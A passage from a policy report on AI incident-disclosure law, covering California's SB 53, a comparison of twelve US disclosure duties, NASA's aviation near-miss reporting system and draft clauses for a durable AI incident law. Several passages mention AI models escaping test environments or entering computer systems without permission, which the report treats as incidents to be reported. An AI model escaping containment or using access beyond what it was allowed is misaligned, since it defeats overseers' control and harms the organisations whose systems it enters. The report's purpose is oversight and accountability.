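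A better rule would require companies to send the state a few lines whenever a model escapes a test environment or enters a system without permission, even if nobody is hurt. They could send the full report once engineers had contained the problem, and report less serious cases in batches. Companies would spend more time on reports and might face more lawsuits, and the state would have to pick out the important cases from many trivial ones. Such a rule would be politically easier to pass now than before, though. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

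### When nobody follows up on a report

Broader reporting helps only if officials have time to read what arrives. US banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 per cent of their reports. Investigators can also search the reports without contacting a bank, so the figure understates how often they use them. Still, banks have good reason to file too many reports, because they risk a penalty for failing to file one but rarely for filing a useless one.

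California has the opposite problem for now, because the reports it requires are few and short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The emergency services office must review the report, but SB 53 does not require an investigation. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) finds that none of the three state laws specifies what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. If the developer deletes the model's logs, a specialist who reads the report a month later may have no evidence to examine.

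The useful follow-up questions are technical. Arnold and Llerena would ask, for instance, how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received and how long OpenAI took to notice. An emergency office needs AI specialists to judge the answers, and it must compete for them with companies that pay far more. SB 53 also limits the office's freedom to seek help. The office can pass incident reports to other agencies, but it must restrict the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

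Late publication limits what people outside the office can do. The office will publish summaries annually, so an incident just after one summary could stay out of the official figures for almost 12 months. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

The clearest sign of weak reception would be that few reports lead to a follow-up question within, say, 30 days. If almost none do, either the reports contain nothing of interest or nobody is reading them properly. The remedy is mostly to hire staff, but also to require developers to keep the relevant logs. As an invented example, if a broader law produced 200 reports a year and each took a specialist 40 hours, the office would need about five specialists, who would cost $1.5 million a year at $300,000 each, including overheads. New York and Illinois already charge developers fees that could pay for such staff.

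Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). The order could shorten the wait for specialists and reporting forms, but the next governor could revoke it. Publishing the number of incidents every three months would be much cheaper than hiring staff. But there are so few large developers that readers might guess which company had reported an incident, so the office would sometimes have to leave out details that other developers could have learned from.

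## Which design features help disclosure duties survive?

Whether a disclosure duty lasts depends partly on its legal form and partly on whether anyone outside the government uses the reports. Seven of the twelve US duties compared below were still producing reports in late November 2026, and five of those seven rest on statutes. But the duty to report company owners was also statutory, and the Treasury still lifted it from every American company. The duty to publish quarterly accounts has lasted since 1970 under a rule that the SEC could rewrite.

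### Twelve duties compared

The columns of the table follow these rules:

- Legal form: the kind of document that creates the duty. A regulation counts as a statute if a permanent law requires the reports. The greenhouse gas rule counts as a regulation because Congress ordered it only in annual spending acts and, outside oil and gas, no permanent law requires the reports.
- Specific text: "Yes" if that document settles who reports, what and when. "Partly" if officials can define a term or threshold that decides how much the reports reveal. "No" if they can exempt most disclosers.
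- Outside users: organised groups, companies or newsrooms that work with the reports.
- Supportive disclosers: a group of those who report gains from the duty, and some of them have backed it publicly.
- Outside enforcer: someone other than the agency in charge and the Justice Department can sue or penalise a discloser that fails to report.
- Duplicate duty: another law, state or country requires some of the same information.
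- Outcome: "Intact" if reports with broadly the same content still arrive, "Narrowed" if they cover less, "Suspended" if the duty is on the books but officials have put off the reports, and "Ended" if officials have withdrawn it.

| Duty to report | Legal form | Specific text | Outside users | Supportive disclosers | Outside enforcer | Duplicate duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone-strike deaths | Executive order | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Ended |
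| Civilian deaths in military operations | Statute | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Intact |
| Toxic releases | Statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Intact |
| Greenhouse gases | Regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Suspended |
| Oil and mining payments | Statute | Partly | Yes | Unclear | No | Partly | Narrowed |
| Company owners | Statute | No | No | No | No | No | Ended for US companies |
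| Climate risks (SEC) | Regulation | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Suspended |
| Quarterly accounts | Regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Intact |
| Mortgage lending | Statute | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Narrowed |
| Largest AI models | Executive order | Partly | No | No | No | No | Ended |
| Agencies' own AI | Statute | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Intact |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Agency order | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Narrowed |

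The table below compares the features, counting a duty as "survived" if it is intact or narrowed. "Partly" counts as a yes for having a duplicate duty but as a no for having a specific text. The fourth row leaves out the unclear case.

| Feature | Survived with it | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Specific text | 3 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Outside users | 7 of 9 | 0 of 3 |
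| Supportive disclosers | 3 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Outside enforcer | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Duplicate duty | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Twelve duties are too few to prove much. If legal form made no difference and seven of the twelve survived at random, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that five or more of the survivors were statutory. The cases are also not a random sample, because people seldom write about duties that run without dispute or lapse unnoticed. The coding of several cases is debatable, and the outcomes for quarterly accounts and greenhouse gas disclosure could change within months.

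The features also tend to occur together. The duties to disclose toxic releases, quarterly accounts and mortgage lending are the only ones with an outside enforcer, but they also have outside users and support from the disclosers, and each has been in force for 40 years or more. Nobody can tell from twelve cases which of these advantages made them last.

### How much a statute protects

A statute can require an agency to keep a disclosure rule in place even when the agency would rather drop it. Congress cancelled the SEC's second rule on oil payments but not the law behind it, so the SEC had to write a third. Earlier, when the SEC was slow to replace the first rule, the charity Oxfam America sued, and in 2015 a court ordered the agency to set a timetable.

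To protect a disclosure duty, a statute has to limit officials' discretion to narrow it, and that limit has to be based on what users would lose. The ownership law let the Treasury exempt any class of company, however large. The 1986 law on toxic releases lets EPA change the quantity at which a plant must report, but the new threshold must still capture a substantial majority of a chemical's total releases. That limit stopped EPA from emptying the inventory, but it did not prevent the weaker rule of 2006, because the limit is based on pounds released and the rule mostly affected small plants.

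Detailed text gave little protection when officials could rewrite it themselves. The greenhouse gas rule is long and precise, but EPA has twice postponed the reports due under it.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". The study mainly concerns North Carolina, where the researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, and it also draws on 49 policy documents from 19 states. The claim about legal form comes from a short comparison with federal, European and Canadian rules.

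These cases suggest that legal form alone does not determine whether AI rules last. In April 2025 the White House replaced a 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI. The new memo dropped the requirements to tell people about the AI and let them opt out, but kept those for appeals and human oversight. All four had been in the same memo, so legal form cannot explain why only two survived. Inventories of agencies' AI also survived a change of president on an executive order alone, before Congress wrote them into law. The European Union legislated rules for high-risk AI and then postponed them. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 before it became law, so it is evidence that statutes are hard to pass but does not show whether they last.

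The paper's distinction between an agency's duty and a person's right is more useful. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people affected by AI, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right, so nobody could take an agency to court for ignoring that duty. Even binding duties can go unfulfilled. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that searched public records for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, and found it for fewer than 40 per cent.

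### Users, supporters and enforcers

None of the three duties without outside users survived, but it is hard to tell whether the lack of users was the cause. The SEC's climate rule and the duty to report on the largest AI models did not last long enough to gain users. Users could not save the drone-strike report either, because they had no way to challenge the president's decision to end it.

Some reporting companies have helped extend disclosure duties as well as defend them. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, companies that led in cutting toxic chemicals successfully pushed for the inventory to cover industries the original law had exempted. Some city banks that had become good at serving high-risk borrowers occasionally argued for mortgage reporting. But EPA proposed to end most greenhouse gas reporting even though it also had business support.

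Some disclosure duties have outside enforcers. Residents can sue a plant for not filing its toxic release report, and the EPA for not maintaining the public database. Stock exchanges can delist a company that stops filing its accounts. Several bank regulators enforce the mortgage law, so a hostile head of one agency cannot end enforcement.

Duplicate duties preserve information but do little to protect the original duty. Officials also use them to justify repeal. The White House did this when it ended a duty to report on drone strikes, and the SEC is citing California's climate laws as a reason to repeal its own climate disclosure rule. Users may be better off with several copies of one report than with several overlapping reports.

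### Fifty years of confidential aviation reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has lasted since 1976 on a weak legal basis. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It is a leading model for collecting reports of near misses, but it is not a transparency mandate because filing is voluntary.

The system began after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

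The FAA tried to collect such reports itself in 1975. Most aviation groups refused to take part because they distrusted an agency that could suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA then brought in NASA as an "honest broker" that had no power to punish anyone (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can now file online or by post. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, though NASA cannot order a correction. Analysts pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents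 to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached.

Reporters get two protections. A regulation forbids the FAA to use their reports in enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will also waive the fine or licence suspension under four conditions, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

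- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Most are copies of reports made to airlines' own reporting programmes. NASA expected about 85 per cent of its aviation reports to come through these programmes, according to its *Supporting Statement* for 2025. Processing all the reports costs around $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

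Fewer than 20 per cent of the reports enter the searchable public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

Almost all of this system rests on an agreement between two agencies and an FAA circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law. The ban on using reports in enforcement is a regulation only because an attempted rollback partly failed. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that the agency would stop waiving penalties. He said the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. He also said one airline was giving its pilots blank forms to protect themselves, and he thought the reports contained little that the FAA didn't already know.

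Pilots and controllers objected at once. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, found that in about 28 per cent of the blocked cases the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. Burton's subcommittee held a hearing, and Bond agreed to negotiate. The compromise narrowed the waiver from everyone involved in a reported incident to only the person who reports it. In return, Eisenbraun explains, the FAA put the ban on using the reports in enforcement into its regulations.

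The same groups still defend the system. In 2025 NASA asked for comments before renewing its permission to collect the reports, and AOPA urged its members, who own or fly aircraft, to respond (*NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). NASA received 640 comments, which it described as overwhelmingly supportive. In October 2026 the FAA extended the approach with an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

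### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality reduces resistance to reporting, but it also leaves fewer people outside the government with a reason to defend the duty. The table includes two duties whose reports only officials or approved institutions could read, and both have ended, at least for US companies. Of the ten duties that gave the public most of the information, seven survived. Confidential duties can last if officials depend on the reports, as they do on banks' reports of suspicious transactions, or if those who file them benefit. Pilots, for example, defend the aviation reporting system because filing a report can save their licence.

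AI developers would have less reason to defend a duty to report confidentially unless it protected them in a similar way, for instance by reducing the penalty for an accident they reported promptly. Removing names from reports would also hide less, because there are few large developers. A company's wish to avoid embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy than a pilot's fear of losing a job.

Aviation combines confidential reporting with public investigation. NASA keeps the sources of near-miss reports secret, while the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident investigations. An AI law could divide incidents in the same way. A developer would report confidentially if its engineers stopped an escaping model before it left the company's network, and publicly if the model hurt someone or broke into another organisation's computers. Engineers could also report near misses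 to a neutral body without going through their employer.

The law would need to distinguish incidents from near misses using facts that outsiders can check. If the distinction depended on how serious the developer thought an incident was, developers would have a reason to call every incident a near miss.

### The main clauses of a durable AI law

A law on AI incidents and capabilities could combine the features that have helped other duties last. In plain words, its main clauses might read:

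1. Duty: From 1 January 2028, every large developer must report any incident in which its model seriously harms someone or enters another organisation's computers without permission. It must also publish a capability report on each new model. The duty applies even if no agency has issued rules or forms, and no official may exempt a class of developers.
2. Dates: The developer sends a short notice within 72 hours of learning of an incident and a full report within 30 days. It publishes the capability report by the day anyone outside the company can use the model.
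3. Publication: The developer posts its own capability reports. The agency posts each full incident report 60 days after receiving it, unless an official signs a public statement explaining a delay of up to 90 days. Near misses remain confidential.
4. Second copy: The developer sends every report to the legislature's auditor at the same time as the agency. If the agency misses a publication date without signing a statement, the auditor publishes the report.
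5. Enforcers: The agency and the attorney general can each seek penalties. Any resident can ask a court to order the release of a report that should be public.
6. Funding: Developers pay an annual fee into an account reserved for this work, which the agency and the auditor can spend without a new vote.
7. Thresholds: The agency can change which models the law covers, as long as the reports still cover at least nine of the ten most capable models on the market.
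8. Reuse: A developer can submit a report it wrote for another government if the report contains all the required facts. If that government ends its own requirement, the duty here continues unchanged.

The first clause avoids the problem that has delayed cyber incident reporting, where companies don't have to report anything until an agency finishes its rule. It also leaves out the exemption power that let the Treasury remove most of the ownership law's effect. The threshold clause adapts the limit in the toxic releases law to count models instead of pounds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers plan for changes to a threshold's measure as well as its value, and this clause would let the agency replace computation with a better measure.

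Each protection has a drawback. Lawsuits could burden a small office, so the draft lets residents sue for a missing document but not for money. A 60-day delay may not be long enough to fix every security flaw. The reuse clause saves developers work only if governments ask for similar facts. The auditor would need secure systems because a second copy gives hackers another place to attack.

### How the draft would fare against five threats

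Either a state legislature or Congress could pass such a law, and each version would have different weaknesses.

| Threat | If a state passed the law | If Congress passed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile president | All of it stays in force | The duty and publication stay, but federal enforcement may stop |
| Hostile agency head | The auditor still publishes, and the attorney general can still sue | The auditor still publishes, and residents can still sue for public reports |
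| Budget cut | Developers still publish, but officials check less | The same |
| Lawsuit | Factual reports probably survive, but assessments of risk may not | The same |
| Federal preemption | Congress could suspend all of it | Does not apply |

A president could still challenge a state law in court or try to withhold federal grants from the state. If the law were federal, the president could tell the agency and the attorney general to stop seeking penalties. Congress could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the law, as the FRONTIER Act would. No clause can prevent informal pressure, though. A developer that depends on government contracts or export licences may write a vague report if officials ask for one.

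A hostile agency head could still delay publication. Suppose a developer files a full incident report on 1 March 2029, due for publication on 30 April. If the agency head does nothing, the auditor publishes it on 1 May. If the agency head signs a statement delaying publication, the report can stay secret until late July, and the agency head might try to renew the delay repeatedly. But each statement would be a dated public document that a court could review.

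A budget cut would harm checking the most, because few officials would be left to ask developers follow-up questions. The public would still get capability reports from developers' websites and, if the auditor had money, incident reports. The fee protects the office from a routine cut, but a legislature can divert the fee or forbid the agency to spend it, as Congress did with emissions reports from livestock farms.

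Companies would probably challenge the law on free-speech grounds. The legislature could put factual requirements, such as dates, model versions and test results, in one section and any requirement to judge risk in another, and state that each section stands if a court strikes down the other. A judge could then block the risk assessments without ending incident reports. Courts might also limit residents' right to sue, especially federal courts, where plaintiffs have to show a concrete injury.

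Federal preemption is the greatest danger to a state disclosure law. A preempted state could probably still ask for the same report from any developer that wanted to sell AI to its agencies, because the preemption proposals that Gaikwad and colleagues reviewed do not restrict state purchasing. That would cover fewer companies and create contract terms instead of a public duty. The most secure arrangement would be a federal law that lets states require more, alongside state laws with the same core text.

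The most the draft can do is ensure that any repeal happens openly, through a vote, because no clause can stop a majority that decides to repeal the law.

### When a durable rule is a mistake

Features that make a disclosure law hard to roll back can also make it hard to improve. Because AI changes quickly, a law that is hard to amend may keep the wrong test or definition in place for years. California's emergency services office, for example, could not widen the definition of an incident after the attack on Hugging Face, because the definition is written into SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes how governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

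A lasting but weak law might also delay a better one, because legislators may see inventories and published plans and conclude that AI is already under control. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection". They present it as a possibility to test and have not shown that it happens.

One answer is to fix the basic duty in statute but review the details regularly. The statute would permanently require developers to report, and would set who receives the reports, when they are due and what the public sees. Every two years, the agency would review the list of tests and the threshold, using evidence of who had used each part of the reports. It could replace an outdated test or drop a question whose answers nobody used, but it could not abolish the reports.

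Congress gave the SEC authority over company accounting standards in 1934, and private expert bodies later wrote most of the detail. When investors lost confidence after share prices fell in 1969 and 1970, a new board with broader membership and more staff replaced the old one. Companies still had to publish accounts throughout this period.

But that history also shows the risk of leaving the details to experts. According to *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, companies did not have to disclose which accounting methods they used until 1963, and most improvements came only after a crisis. A fixed review date would force the agency to review the rules even in years without a crisis. It would also give lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken them, and developers would follow the details more closely than the public would.

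A sunset clause ends a duty unless legislators agree to renew it, which let one senator hold up renewal of the law on sharing cyber threats. If the law required a scheduled review instead, the existing rules would continue until officials adopted new ones. Some bad rules would last longer, but a single opponent could not end the duty by blocking a vote.

The case for writing disclosure rules into statute is stronger for incidents than for capabilities. In ten years, officials will still want to know what a model did, when it happened and who was harmed, but they may have little use for a capability test that researchers designed in 2026.
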